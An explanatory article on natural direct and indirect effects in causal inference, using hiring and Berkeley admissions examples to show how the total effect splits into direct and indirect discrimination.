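# Natural direct and natural indirect effects as tools for separating direct and indirect discrimination

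## Direct and indirect discrimination, and the causal terms needed to tell them apart

The natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect are quantities from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if something were different. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined them in 2001 in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. They divide the influence of a trait such as sex or race on a decision into a part that bypasses intermediate variables, such as a job applicant's qualifications, and a part that runs through them. Pearl used sex discrimination in hiring as one of his examples, and researchers who study fairness in automated decisions have since adopted the two effects to distinguish direct from indirect discrimination.

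Suppose an employer hires women at a lower rate than men. The people reading the applications may mark women down for being women, or they may hold everyone to the same criteria, which fewer women meet. The law treats these two cases differently, but the hiring rates are consistent with both. The employer would want to know which is happening, as would a court hearing a complaint or an auditor checking the firm's hiring software.

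### Two kinds of discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, a trait such as sex or race on which the law forbids discrimination. Under the European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006), which covers men and women at work, it occurs when an employer treats someone worse, because of sex, than a person of the other sex is or "would be" treated in a comparable position. A woman may therefore compare herself with a hypothetical man. The legal scholar Colm O'Cinneide notes that the EU's directives on race, religion and other grounds define direct discrimination in essentially the same way. American lawyers call it disparate treatment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work, makes it unlawful to refuse to hire someone "because of" that person's race, color, religion, sex or national origin.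 Examples from the European Commission (2014) include an employer who will not recruit a person because she is Muslim and an estate agent who will not rent to someone because of skin colour.

Indirect discrimination works through a rule that looks neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Discrimination* gives the example of an employer who fires everyone shorter than 5′10″. The rule does not mention sex, and the employer may never think about sex when applying it, but it removes far more women than men. Under the EU directive, such a rule is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The American term is disparate impact. Once a complainant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, Title VII requires the employer to show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. A fire department might be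 able to show this for a height rule, but an accounting firm presumably could not. Business necessity is no defence to a claim of intentional discrimination.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination by the route from the trait to the disadvantage, not by intent. In direct discrimination against women, the route passes through the decision-maker's idea of the person as a woman, whereas in indirect discrimination it passes through something else that differs between the groups, such as height or a diploma. Causal diagrams can show these routes. On this account, a manager with an unconscious bias against women discriminates directly without meaning to, and a misogynist who picks the height rule because it will exclude women discriminates indirectly on purpose. American usage is less consistent, since the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which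 enforces Title VII, has used "disparate treatment" as another name for intentional discrimination.

### Why the hiring gap does not settle the matter

The simplest diagram for hiring has three variables and two routes:

sex (X) → qualifications (M) → hiring (Y)

sex (X) → hiring (Y)

An arrow means that the first variable may affect the second, though the effect could be zero. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that a missing arrow is the stronger claim, because it rules the effect out. Qualifications are a mediator here, a variable that the protected attribute affects and that in turn affects the decision. Any direct discrimination travels along the lower arrow. Indirect discrimination travels along the upper route, but so does much influence that nobody would call discrimination, such as a hospital's preference for surgeons with surgical training.

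A structural causal model turns the diagram into equations, one for each variable, stating how its causes produce it:

X = f_X(U_X)

M = f_M(X, U_M)

Y = f_Y(X, M, U_Y)

The U terms stand for everything the model leaves out, such as talent, luck or the impression an applicant makes at interview. A hiring model in *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* (2019) also has a fourth variable, the applicant's background, which depends on sex and affects both qualifications and hiring.

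With equations in hand it is easy to see what goes wrong if one looks at the gap alone. The worked example from Plečko and Bareinboim is university admission, with the applicant's choice of department in the place of qualifications. Half the women apply to science and half to arts. Men are likelier to choose science, by an amount λ. A woman applying to arts gets in with probability 0.1; applying to science raises anyone's probability by β, and being a man raises it by α. Women's admission rate is then 0.1 + 0.5β and men's is 0.1 + α + (0.5 + λ)β, which makes the gap between them

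α + λβ.

The first term corresponds to the lower arrow, which runs directly from sex to the decision. The second corresponds to the route through the department. Plečko and Bareinboim set α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7 to match a 14-point gap in real admission records from the University of California, Berkeley. In this model, 59% of men and 45% of women are admitted, and the committee pays no attention to sex. If instead λ = 0 and α = 0.14, with β still at 0.7, men and women choose departments in the same proportions and the committee favours men in every department, but the admission rates are again 59% and 45%.

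We could not distinguish these two universities from admission rates by sex alone, however much data we had. Data on departments would help, but only together with assumptions about what causes what.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention changes one variable from outside and leaves the rest of the system to respond. In the model, this means replacing that variable's equation with a fixed value. Setting X to "woman" for every applicant removes f_X, while qualifications and hiring still follow from their own equations. This differs from selecting the women in the data, because the women who applied may differ from the men in many ways unrelated to sex. Under the intervention, the same applicants appear on both sides of the comparison. Pearl notes that for most causes, a randomised experiment can estimate the effect of an intervention.

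An experimenter can randomise what an employer believes about an applicant's sex, though not the sex itself. *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* describes a committee that receives no clue to the applicant's sex, or a false or random one. Such an experiment acts only on the lower arrow. It doesn't change any effect of sex on the applicant's qualifications, because those were formed years before the committee received the file.

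A counterfactual question is about one particular case, such as whether a woman whom an employer turned down would have got the job had she been a man. To answer it in a structural model, we keep her U terms fixed, change X, and run the equations again. In the first version of the admissions model, where the committee is impartial, we can give each applicant two numbers between 0 and 1, the first for leaning towards science and the second for the interview, with lower meaning stronger. A woman chooses science if her first number is below 0.5, and a man does if his is below 0.7. The committee admits arts applicants whose second number is below 0.1 and science applicants whose second number is below 0.8.

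Suppose a woman with the numbers 0.6 and 0.5 applies to arts and is rejected. If she had been a man with the same numbers, she would have applied to science and been admitted, even though the committee ignored her sex. She would still have been rejected had she been a man who applied to arts. The natural effects are defined using counterfactuals like this last one, in which sex changes but the mediator keeps its original value.

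Real data never contain both outcomes in a counterfactual comparison. The records show the decision the woman received, but not the one she would have received had she been a man.

### The total effect and the observed gap

The observed gap is the difference in decision rates between the groups as they appear in the data. With women as x1 and men as x0, the reference group, it is

E(Y | X = x1) − E(Y | X = x0),

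where E stands for the average and Y is 1 for a hire and 0 otherwise, so a negative number means that women do worse. The total effect is the corresponding difference between two interventions: the hiring rate if every applicant were a woman, minus the rate if every applicant were a man, with qualifications and everything else downstream of sex free to respond. If Y_x is the decision an applicant would get with sex set to x, the total effect is

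E(Y_x1) − E(Y_x0).

It covers both routes in the diagram at once, and nothing else.

The observed gap and the total effect can differ. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, made up a table of 24 job applicants. Because the applicants are fictional, the table can also list how each would have fared as a member of the other sex. Five of the 12 women and five of the 12 men get a job, so the observed gap is zero. But 12 of the 24 would get a job if all were women and only nine if all were men, so the total effect is 12.5 percentage points in women's favour. The two measures differ because the men in the table differ from the women in more than sex. If those 12 men had been women, seven would have got a job, compared with five of the actual women.

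Differences of this kind usually come from a confounder. In the basic case, this is a variable that is associated with both the protected attribute and the decision but is not an effect of the attribute. If the women who apply to a firm happen to be younger than the men, and the firm prefers older applicants, age is a confounder. Being a woman does not make anyone younger, but the firm's preference for older applicants still produces a gap between the sexes. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) gives a hiring example where the protected attribute is political belief. Richer candidates tend to be more conservative, and they also attend more reputable universities. An employer who cares only about universities will then select more conservatives than liberals, even though politics plays no part in the decision.

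The observed gap is therefore the total effect plus a non-causal remainder, often called the spurious effect. The remainder may be small. In an income example from *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026), women are about 19 points more likely than men to have a low income. Under the causal diagram assumed there, most of this gap is causal, and the direct effect is about 16 points. A different diagram could have split the gap differently, even with the same data.

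### Comparing equally qualified men and women

One way to look for direct discrimination, though not a complete one, is to check whether an employer hires men and women with the same qualifications at the same rate. This is sound in the three-variable diagram because holding the mediator, qualifications, fixed blocks the indirect path. Binkyte and colleagues likewise observe that, in the Berkeley case, comparing men and women within departments picks up only the direct path.

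A second kind of confounder affects both the mediator and the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the men and half the women in a town come from well-off homes, and that everyone from a well-off home gets a degree. Among people from poorer homes, half the men and none of the women get one. An employer hires 60% of male graduates from well-off homes and 30% of those from poorer homes, and hires women at a rate ten percentage points lower than men from the same background. Two thirds of the male graduates come from well-off homes, so the employer hires 50% of male graduates. All the female graduates come from well-off homes, so the employer hires 60 minus 10, or 50%, of them too. The equal rates hide the penalty against women because female graduates come from wealthier homes, on average, than male graduates. An analyst who doesn't know about family wealth cannot detect the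 penalty.

Even without hidden confounders, a like-for-like comparison gives a separate result for each level of qualification, and these results may differ. In the table from Makhlouf and colleagues, the mediating variable is the type of job. Among applicants for jobs with flexible hours, a quarter of both men and women succeed. For jobs with fixed hours, three quarters of women succeed and half of men do. Two thirds of the men applied for fixed-hours jobs, but only one third of the women did, so the average direct effect of sex depends on whose choices are used to weight the two results. Women are about 17 percentage points ahead using the men's choices and about 8 points ahead using the women's. The definition of the natural direct effect includes a rule for which group's choices to use.

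A like-for-like comparison cannot detect indirect discrimination. Among people of the same height, the employer with the 5′10″ rule treats men and women identically, so the comparison shows no discrimination even if the rule excludes many women. Holding qualifications fixed leaves only the direct arrow, but the direct arrow has no variable on it to hold fixed, so no comparison of this type can isolate the route through qualifications. Pearl observed that the idea of an indirect effect had seemed to have no operational meaning for this reason, and set out to give it one.

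## How the two natural effects are defined and calculated

Pearl began with the direct effect and took its definition from a 1996 ruling by a US federal appeals court. Bethlehem Steel had dismissed Cathy Carson, who was white, before the end of her probation. The supervisor who dismissed her and the employee who replaced her were also white, but she claimed that the company had acted because of her race and should have dismissed a black co-worker instead. In the ruling, available as FindLaw's *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*, the judges wrote that the central question in any employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee's race, age, sex, religion or national origin had been different "and everything else had remained the same".

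A lower court had thought that Carson's white replacement ruled out a claim of race discrimination, but the appeals judges disagreed. In their example, an employer keeps black workers only if they rank in the top quarter of its staff, but keeps white workers who rank in the top half. It lets go a black employee at the 60th percentile. This is discrimination, even if another black worker later gets the post, because a white employee with the same ranking would have stayed. Carson still lost, because the company said she was a mediocre employee who did not get on with her colleagues, and the judges agreed that she had not raised enough doubt about this explanation to justify a trial.

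The test is easy to apply to a worker whose ranking is already known. It is harder to apply when the trait has also affected the worker's other characteristics. A woman who had been a man all her life might have gone to a different school or learned a different trade, so not everything else would have stayed the same. The court's wording excludes such changes, so we must imagine an employee of the other sex with this employee's current qualifications. Pearl called the criterion "doubly-hypothetical" because it changes the employee's sex but keeps the qualifications as they would have been without that change.

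To write this as a formula, let Y(x) be the decision an applicant would get with sex set to x, which the previous section wrote as Y_x. Let M(x) be the qualifications that the same applicant would have with sex set to x, and let Y(x, m) be the decision with sex set to x and qualifications set to m. As before, x0 is a man and x1 a woman. For this applicant, sex has a natural direct effect on the decision if

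Y(x1, M(x0)) ≠ Y(x0).

The term on the right is the decision the employer would make if the applicant were a man. The term on the left is the decision if the applicant were a woman with the qualifications she would have had as a man. Only sex differs between the two, so any difference in the decision must come through the direct arrow from sex to the decision.

Pearl presents this as a literal translation of the court's criterion. A woman suing an employer would typically make the opposite comparison, asking how the employer would have treated a man with her qualifications. This means comparing Y(x1) with Y(x0, M(x1)), with "woman" as the reference value. The calculations below follow Pearl, who uses "man" as the reference value in the hiring example.

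The formula, like the ruling, concerns one person. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell stress in their textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (2016) that the court's question is about the individual plaintiff, not the hiring rates of groups. Researchers usually report averages of such individual comparisons.

Robins and Greenland (1992) defined a direct effect in this way before Pearl did, in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. They were working in epidemiology, on how much of an exposure's effect on disease passes through an intermediate variable. Their "pure direct effect" is the effect the exposure would have if something blocked its influence on the intermediate variable. Robins and Richardson (2010) recount in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* that Pearl adopted this definition and changed the name to "natural".

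Robins and Greenland also showed that, without special assumptions, an experimenter who randomises only the exposure cannot separate its direct and indirect effects, even in a crossover trial, in which each person receives both treatments in turn. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, says this result led researchers to neglect natural effects for nine years because they thought the effects had no empirical content. His 2001 paper revived interest by working out when the effects can be determined from data and by describing practical decisions that require knowing them.

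### Giving everyone the same qualifications

The older way to measure a direct effect is to fix the mediator at one value for everybody. We can see what this involves with an invented employer whose applicants are either qualified or unqualified:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who are qualified | 60% | 40% |
| Hiring rate among the qualified | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Hiring rate among the unqualified | 0.3 | 0.2 |

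We assume no confounding, so the rates in the table are also the rates we would find if we set sex and qualifications by intervention. The employer hires 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 of the men and 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36 of the women. The total effect of being a woman instead of a man is 0.36 − 0.60 = −0.24.

The controlled direct effect is the effect of the trait when the mediator has one chosen value m for everyone:

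CDE(m) = E[Y(x1, m)] − E[Y(x0, m)].

This employer has two controlled direct effects. If every applicant were qualified, being a woman would change the chance of a job by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If no applicant were qualified, it would change the chance by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Both are answers to sensible questions, and an experimenter who could randomise both the trait and the mediator could measure them. But the firm's real applicants are a mixture of qualified and unqualified people, and neither number measures the effect of direct discrimination on that mixture. Robins and Richardson note that a controlled direct effect can also be zero at one level of the mediator and not at another. This would happen if an employer never hired unqualified applicants but preferred men among the qualified.

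Pearl explained the difference between controlled and natural effects with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may alter how well the drug works. Suppose we want to know whether an untreated patient would improve on the drug, apart from any change it causes in their aspirin use. In what Pearl calls the prescriptive reading, which leads to the controlled direct effect, we hold the patient to a chosen dose of aspirin both with and without the drug. The natural direct effect comes from the descriptive reading, where we leave the aspirin at whatever this patient takes when not on the drug.

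Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If we add the drug but keep the aspirin at zero, its level without the drug, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If we instead fix the aspirin at a positive dose, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero.

The same thing can happen in hiring. Some applicants would be unqualified whichever sex they were, and the employer would reject them, so for them the natural direct effect is zero. If they were qualified, though, the employer might hire them as men but reject them as women, so a controlled effect would reveal a bias that these applicants never encounter.

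Pearl recommends the controlled effect for policies that set a variable to a particular level, and the natural effect for policies that strengthen or weaken a process while leaving that variable at each person's own level. A firm that intends to train every applicant to the same standard before choosing between them would want CDE(qualified). An auditor who wants to know how much the firm's present treatment of women reduces their chances of being chosen, given that applicants differ, would want natural effects. These require more information. We can fix the aspirin at a chosen dose without knowing what the patient would otherwise take, but to leave it at its natural level, we have to know that level.

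### The natural direct effect, one run at a time

For one applicant, the natural direct effect is the difference Y(x1, M(x0)) − Y(x0). For a population it is the average of these differences:

NDE = E[Y(x1, M(x0))] − E[Y(x0)].

The awkward part is Y(x1, M(x0)), a nested counterfactual: the decision under one value of the trait, with the mediator at the value it would have had under the other. Written with the functions of the structural model from the previous section, the nested counterfactual is

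f_Y(x1, f_M(x0, U_M), U_Y).

In the nested counterfactual, the applicant is a man in the inner function and a woman in the outer one. We can calculate it by running the model twice with the same U terms.

As in the admissions example, each applicant has two independent numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first is now for acquiring qualifications, and the second is again for the interview. A man is qualified if his first number is below 0.6, and a woman if hers is below 0.4. The employer hires anyone whose second number is below the hiring rate in the table for their sex and qualification. Suppose an applicant has the numbers 0.5 and 0.7.

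In the first run we set sex to "man" and look only at qualifications. The applicant's first number, 0.5, is below the men's threshold of 0.6, so the applicant is qualified. This is M(x0). In the second run we set sex to "woman" but keep the value "qualified" from the first run. Using the equation for qualifications again would make the applicant unqualified, because 0.5 is above the women's threshold of 0.4. The applicant's second number, 0.7, is above the hiring threshold of 0.6 for qualified women, so the employer rejects the applicant.

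If the applicant had been a man with the same qualifications, the threshold would have been 0.8 and the applicant would have got the job. The natural direct effect for this applicant is therefore 0 − 1 = −1.

For the average, we do the same with everybody. The first run makes 60% of applicants qualified, as men are. In the second run the employer treats all of them as women, hiring 0.6 of the qualified and 0.2 of the unqualified:

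E[Y(x1, M(x0))] = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44.

The rate for men is 0.60, so NDE = 0.44 − 0.60 = −0.16.

When there is no confounding, Pearl shows that we do not need the individual numbers at all. The average follows from rates that an auditor could read off the firm's records:

NDE = Σ_m [E(Y | x1, m) − E(Y | x0, m)] P(m | x0).

The sum runs over the values of the mediator. The difference in square brackets is the controlled direct effect at each value, and P(m | x0) is the share of the reference group with that value. In the example, the penalty of 0.2 applies to the 60% who would be qualified as men and the penalty of 0.1 to the other 40%:

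0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × (−0.1) = −0.16.

So the natural direct effect is a weighted average of the controlled direct effects, with weights from the reference group. If men are the reference group in the fictional table from Makhlouf and colleagues, we weight by the men's job choices. The weights make no difference if the penalty is the same at every level of the mediator. In the admissions model, for instance, being a man added α to the chance of a place in every department, so every controlled direct effect of being a woman was −α, and the natural direct effect was too.

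### A combination that nobody observes

The firm treated every man in its records as a man and every woman as a woman, so the records contain nobody with the qualifications they would have had as a man and the treatment they would have received as a woman. The formula above combines information about different people to get 0.44, which is why it needs assumptions about confounding.

Robins and Greenland described an experiment that would measure the quantity directly, and Robins and Richardson repeat the description to show why the experiment is usually impossible. The experimenter would withhold the exposure, record the level that the intermediate variable took, return each person to their state before the experiment, and then apply the exposure while holding the intermediate variable at the recorded level. The obstacle is the third step. If the outcome is death, for example, anyone who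 died when the exposure was withheld cannot be returned to their earlier state.

The combination can sometimes be produced in another way. Robins and Richardson discuss a nicotine-free cigarette, an example in the spirit of Pearl's. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in a cigarette cause heart attacks without affecting blood pressure. Smokers who switched to the new cigarette would then have the blood pressure of non-smokers but still suffer the other harms of smoking. If X is smoking and M is blood pressure, their rate of heart attacks would be E[Y(x1, M(x0))]. The manufacturer has split smoking into two parts and removed one of them, so nobody has to set anyone's blood pressure to a particular level.

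Something similar may be possible in hiring if the direct effect works entirely through the employer's belief about an applicant's sex. Sending out men's real applications under women's names would combine men's qualifications with the employer's treatment of women.

Pearl used the headache drug to show why the average natural direct effect is useful. A manufacturer is considering removing the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still work. A controlled effect would measure this for a population in which everyone takes the same dose of aspirin, but the manufacturer's customers take different amounts, partly for headaches that have nothing to do with the drug. Removing the side effect would stop the drug from causing headaches but leave other headaches as they were, so it is not equivalent to setting the variable "headache" to zero for everyone.

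### Switching off the direct path

The indirect effect has no controlled version, because the direct arrow has no variable on it to hold fixed. Before 2001, one could still subtract a direct effect from the total effect and call the remainder indirect. This gives a sensible answer in a linear model, where the effects of different routes add, but in other models the remainder depends on the level at which the mediator is fixed. In the hiring example, where the total effect is −0.24, the remainder is −0.04 if we subtract CDE(qualified) and −0.14 if we subtract CDE(unqualified).

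Pearl's solution was to switch off a path where no variable could be fixed. The trait X appears in two places in the structural model, as an input to qualifications and as an input to the decision. An ordinary intervention on sex changes both inputs together. Pearl changes one and leaves the other at the reference value. To switch off the direct path, we write x0 permanently into the hiring equation:

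M = f_M(X, U_M)

Y = f_Y(x0, M, U_Y)

If we now change X from man to woman, the change can affect the decision only through qualifications, because the employer in this altered model treats everyone as a man. The total effect of X in the altered model is the natural indirect effect in the original one. To get the natural direct effect, we would instead set X to x0 in the equation for qualifications and leave X free in the equation for hiring. Khamseh (2025) teaches the indirect effect with the same hiring example in *Methods for Causal Inference*, a lecture course at the University of Edinburgh, and describes it as "freezing" the direct effect while qualifications change as they naturally would.

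For one applicant, the natural indirect effect is Y(x0, M(x1)) − Y(x0). On average it is

NIE = E[Y(x0, M(x1))] − E[Y(x0)].

In the drug example, this means withholding the drug from patients while giving each one as much aspirin as they would have taken if they had received the drug. Any change in their condition must then be due to the aspirin.

For the applicant with the numbers 0.5 and 0.7, the first run now sets sex to "woman". The applicant is unqualified in this run, because 0.5 is above 0.4. In the second run, the employer treats the applicant as an unqualified man, for whom the threshold is 0.3, and again rejects the applicant. The natural indirect effect for this person is −1, like the natural direct effect. The applicant would have lost the job through either change alone, being treated as a woman or having the qualifications they would have had as a woman.

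Other applicants are vulnerable on only one side:

| Applicant's two numbers | Man, Y(x0) | Treated as a woman, with a man's qualifications, Y(x1, M(x0)) | Treated as a man, with a woman's qualifications, Y(x0, M(x1)) | Woman, Y(x1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | job | no job | job | no job |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | job | job | no job | no job |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | job | no job | no job | no job |

The first applicant would be qualified either way, so only the employer's treatment matters. The second would do well enough at interview to meet the employer's stricter standard for qualified women, but would not have the qualification as a woman. The three applicants look the same in the outer columns, since each would get the job as a man but not as a woman.

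Over the whole population, the first run makes 40% of applicants qualified, as women are, and in the second run the employer applies the men's hiring rates:

E[Y(x0, M(x1))] = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50.

So NIE = 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. The corresponding formula for use with records, again assuming no confounding, is

NIE = Σ_m E(Y | x0, m) [P(m | x1) − P(m | x0)].

The square brackets contain the difference between the proportions of women and men at each level of qualification. Women are 20 percentage points less likely to be qualified and 20 points more likely to be unqualified, which gives 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.2 = −0.10. The calculation is shorter when the mediator has only two values. Qualifications raise a man's chance of a job by 0.5 and women are 0.2 less likely to have them, which gives 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.10. Pearl points out that this generalises an older method for linear models,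 which multiplied the effect of the cause on the mediator by the effect of the mediator on the outcome. The term λβ in the admissions model is also a product of this kind.

The benefit of qualifications in this product is the benefit to men. For women it is only 0.4, but the natural indirect effect leaves that figure out because it is calculated as if the employer treated everyone as a man. The choice of which group's benefit to use can make a large difference. In an invented example from Pearl, a training programme encourages pupils to do more homework, and the share who do a lot of it rises from 40% to 75%. Homework raises the chance of passing the exam from 0.4 to 0.8 for pupils on the programme, but only from 0.2 to 0.3 for the others. The natural indirect effect uses the figures for pupils not on the programme and comes to 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035. Extra homework without the programme would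 therefore raise the pass rate by only 3.5 percentage points, although homework helps pupils on the programme much more.

### What the two numbers predict

Each of the four hiring rates in the running example comes from choosing one sex for the equation that produces qualifications and one for the equation that produces the decision.

| Qualifications as for | Treatment as for | Hiring rate | Difference from men's rate |
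|---|---|---|---|
| men | men | 0.60 | 0 |
| men | women | 0.44 | −0.16 (NDE) |
| women | men | 0.50 | −0.10 (NIE) |
| women | women | 0.36 | −0.24 (total effect) |

The two natural effects add up to −0.26 rather than −0.24 because the penalty for being a woman is larger among the qualified than among the unqualified.

Pearl gave each effect a practical interpretation. The natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring rate if employers were instructed to treat men's applications as though they came from women. The rate would fall from 0.60 to 0.44. The natural indirect effect is the change in men's hiring rate if men had the same distribution of qualifications as women and employers treated them as they do now. The rate would fall from 0.60 to 0.50. The second interpretation depends only on the distribution, so it is enough for 40% of the men to be qualified, whether or not they are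 the ones who would have been qualified as women.

Nobody is likely to adopt either policy, but the same two numbers are relevant to policies that people do propose. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell imagine a policy maker who wants to reduce the hiring gap and can either make hiring blind to sex or give women the same education and job training as men. Both options are expensive, and each would replace an existing process with another rather than set sex or qualifications to a particular value.

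If blind hiring worked, employers would treat women as they now treat men. Women would still have women's qualifications, so their hiring rate would be 0.50, against 0.60 for men. The remaining gap of 10 points is the size of the natural indirect effect. If instead the education programme worked and employers went on as before, women would have men's qualifications and their hiring rate would be 0.44, still against 0.60 for men. The remaining gap of 16 points is the size of the natural direct effect. The gap today is 24 points, so blind hiring would close 14 points and the education programme 8. With different figures, the education programme could close more of the gap than blind hiring. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell remark that if nearly all of the gap came from employers' prejudice, the policy maker could save the money that educational reform would cost.

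Pearl suggested in 2001 that the indirect effect could predict the result of banning employers from asking applicants about their sex, and that it could be calculated from data collected before the ban. His condition was that employers have no other indication of an applicant's sex. This is hard to meet, because a first name or the name of a girls' school would be enough to let sex still affect hiring directly.

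The prediction also depends on what employers do once they cannot tell men from women. The natural indirect effect is correct if they treat everyone as they now treat men. If they treated everyone as they now treat women, they would hire 44% of the men and 36% of the women, leaving a gap of 8 percentage points instead of 10. An employer with a fixed number of posts could do neither. With equal numbers of male and female applicants, the firm in the example now hires 48% of all applicants. It would have to hire 55% if it treated everyone as a man and 40% if it treated everyone as a woman. To fill the same number of posts as now, it would need a standard in between, and the gap would depend on how much weight that standard gave to qualifications.

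## How the two effects relate to the total effect and the observed gap

In the hiring example, the natural direct effect is −0.16, the natural indirect effect is −0.10 and the total effect is −0.24. If an auditor divided each natural effect by the total effect, the employer's treatment of women would account for 67% of it and their qualifications for 42%. These calculations are correct, but the shares add up to more than 100% because both natural effects are measured from men's hiring rate. To split the total effect into two parts that add up to it, we have to measure one of them from a different starting point.

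### Pearl's identity

To get from men's hiring rate to women's, we must change both the employer's treatment and the applicants' qualifications. If we change the treatment first, the hiring rate falls from 0.60 to 0.44, and this fall of 0.16 is the natural direct effect. When we then change the qualifications, the rate falls to 0.36. This second fall is 0.08, not 0.10, because the employer is now treating everyone as a woman, and qualifications help women less than men.

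We can write the same two steps for any model by adding and subtracting the nested counterfactual:

E[Y(x1)] − E[Y(x0)] = {E[Y(x1, M(x0))] − E[Y(x0)]} − {E[Y(x1, M(x0))] − E[Y(x1)]}.

The first pair of braces contains the natural direct effect. The second contains a natural indirect effect with "woman" as the reference value, since it starts from women's hiring rate and gives the applicants the qualifications they would have had as men. With arrows for the direction of the change, this is the identity that Pearl proved in 2001:

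total effect = NDE(x0→x1) − NIE(x1→x0).

The minus sign is there because the indirect effect runs in the opposite direction, from woman to man. In the example, NIE(x1→x0) is 0.44 − 0.36 = +0.08, and −0.16 − 0.08 = −0.24. If we change the qualifications before the treatment, we get a second identity:

total effect = NIE(x0→x1) − NDE(x1→x0) = −0.10 − 0.14 = −0.24.

The two reversed effects, 0.14 and 0.08, are the 14 points that blind hiring alone would close and the 8 points that the education programme alone would close. Both are measured from women's present hiring rate, because each policy changes something for women. Together the policies would close all 24 points, not just 22, because each closes two more points when it comes second. Blind hiring would close 14 points if it came first and 16 if it followed the education programme, which would itself close 8 points if it came first and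 10 if it came second.

### Interaction between sex and qualifications

The two missing percentage points arise because the penalty for being a woman is 0.1 larger among qualified applicants. This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. With a two-valued mediator, the discrepancy equals the difference in the direct effect between the two levels multiplied by the difference between women and men in the share who are qualified: (−0.1) × (−0.2) = 0.02.

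The sum of the two natural effects is two points larger than the total effect because it counts 4% of applicants twice and leaves out another 2%. The 4%, who include the applicant with the numbers 0.5 and 0.7, would lose the job through either change alone, so both natural effects include them. The 2% would lose the job only if both changes happened together, so neither natural effect includes them. For instance, someone with the numbers 0.5 and 0.25 would get the job as a qualified woman or as an unqualified man, but not as an unqualified woman.

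Suppose instead that the employer hired 70% of qualified women, so that the penalty was 0.1 at both levels of qualification. Women's hiring rate would then be 0.40, and the total effect of −0.20 would be the sum of a natural direct effect of −0.10 and a natural indirect effect of −0.10. When the mediator has two values and sex affects it, the two effects add up to the total effect only if sex and the mediator do not interact. Pearl points out that they always add up in linear models, where reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect.

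Interaction here is measured in percentage points. If an employer hired women at half the men's rate at every level of qualification, the ratio would be constant, but the penalty would be 40 points where the men's rate was 80% and 15 points where it was 30%. The natural direct and indirect effects would therefore not add up to the total effect.

### "Pure" and "total" versions

Each effect therefore has two versions, depending on whether we change its route first or second. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) calls them "pure" and "total", in line with Robins and Greenland's "pure direct effect". The pure version measures the effect of changing one route while the other is at its reference value. The total version measures that effect after the other route has changed, so it includes the interaction.

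| Order of changes | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment first | −0.16 (pure) | −0.08 (total) | −0.24 |
| Qualifications first | −0.14 (total) | −0.10 (pure) | −0.24 |

Pearl's NDE and NIE are both pure effects, so they do not generally sum to the total effect. The total effect is the pure direct effect plus the total indirect effect, or the total direct effect plus the pure indirect effect. Nabi and Benkeser note that these two decompositions agree if there is no interaction on the additive scale, but generally differ otherwise.

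Papers define "natural indirect effect" differently, so anyone comparing published figures has to check which version each paper uses. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, keep Pearl's definition, which gives −0.10 for the hiring example. Plečko and Bareinboim define the effect for the reverse transition, which gives +0.08 even though women are worse off. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* also subtracts a reversed indirect effect when it splits the income gap between men and women. Authors who want a plain sum may report the total version, −0.08. The reference group also varies. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's hiring examples, x0 stands for women, which reverses the signs again.

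### The Berkeley admissions figures

In the hiring example the choice of version moves each effect by only two points. It matters much more in the records of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, a help page for the statistical software R, gives totals for the six largest departments: they admitted 1,198 of 2,691 men and 557 of 1,835 women. The University of Toronto's *Logistic Reggression on the Berkrley Graduate Admissions Data* lists the counts for each department, from which we can calculate the rates:

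| Department | Men applying | Men's admission rate | Women applying | Women's admission rate | Women minus men (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62.1% | 108 | 82.4% | +20.3 |
| B | 560 | 63.0% | 25 | 68.0% | +5.0 |
| C | 325 | 36.9% | 593 | 34.1% | −2.9 |
| D | 417 | 33.1% | 375 | 34.9% | +1.8 |
| E | 191 | 27.7% | 393 | 23.9% | −3.8 |
| F | 373 | 5.9% | 341 | 7.0% | +1.1 |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% | −14.2 |

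The last column uses unrounded rates. Women had higher admission rates than men in four of the six departments, but their overall rate was 14.2 percentage points lower. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because over half of the men applied to A or B, which admitted most of their applicants, while over 90% of the women applied to the four harder departments.

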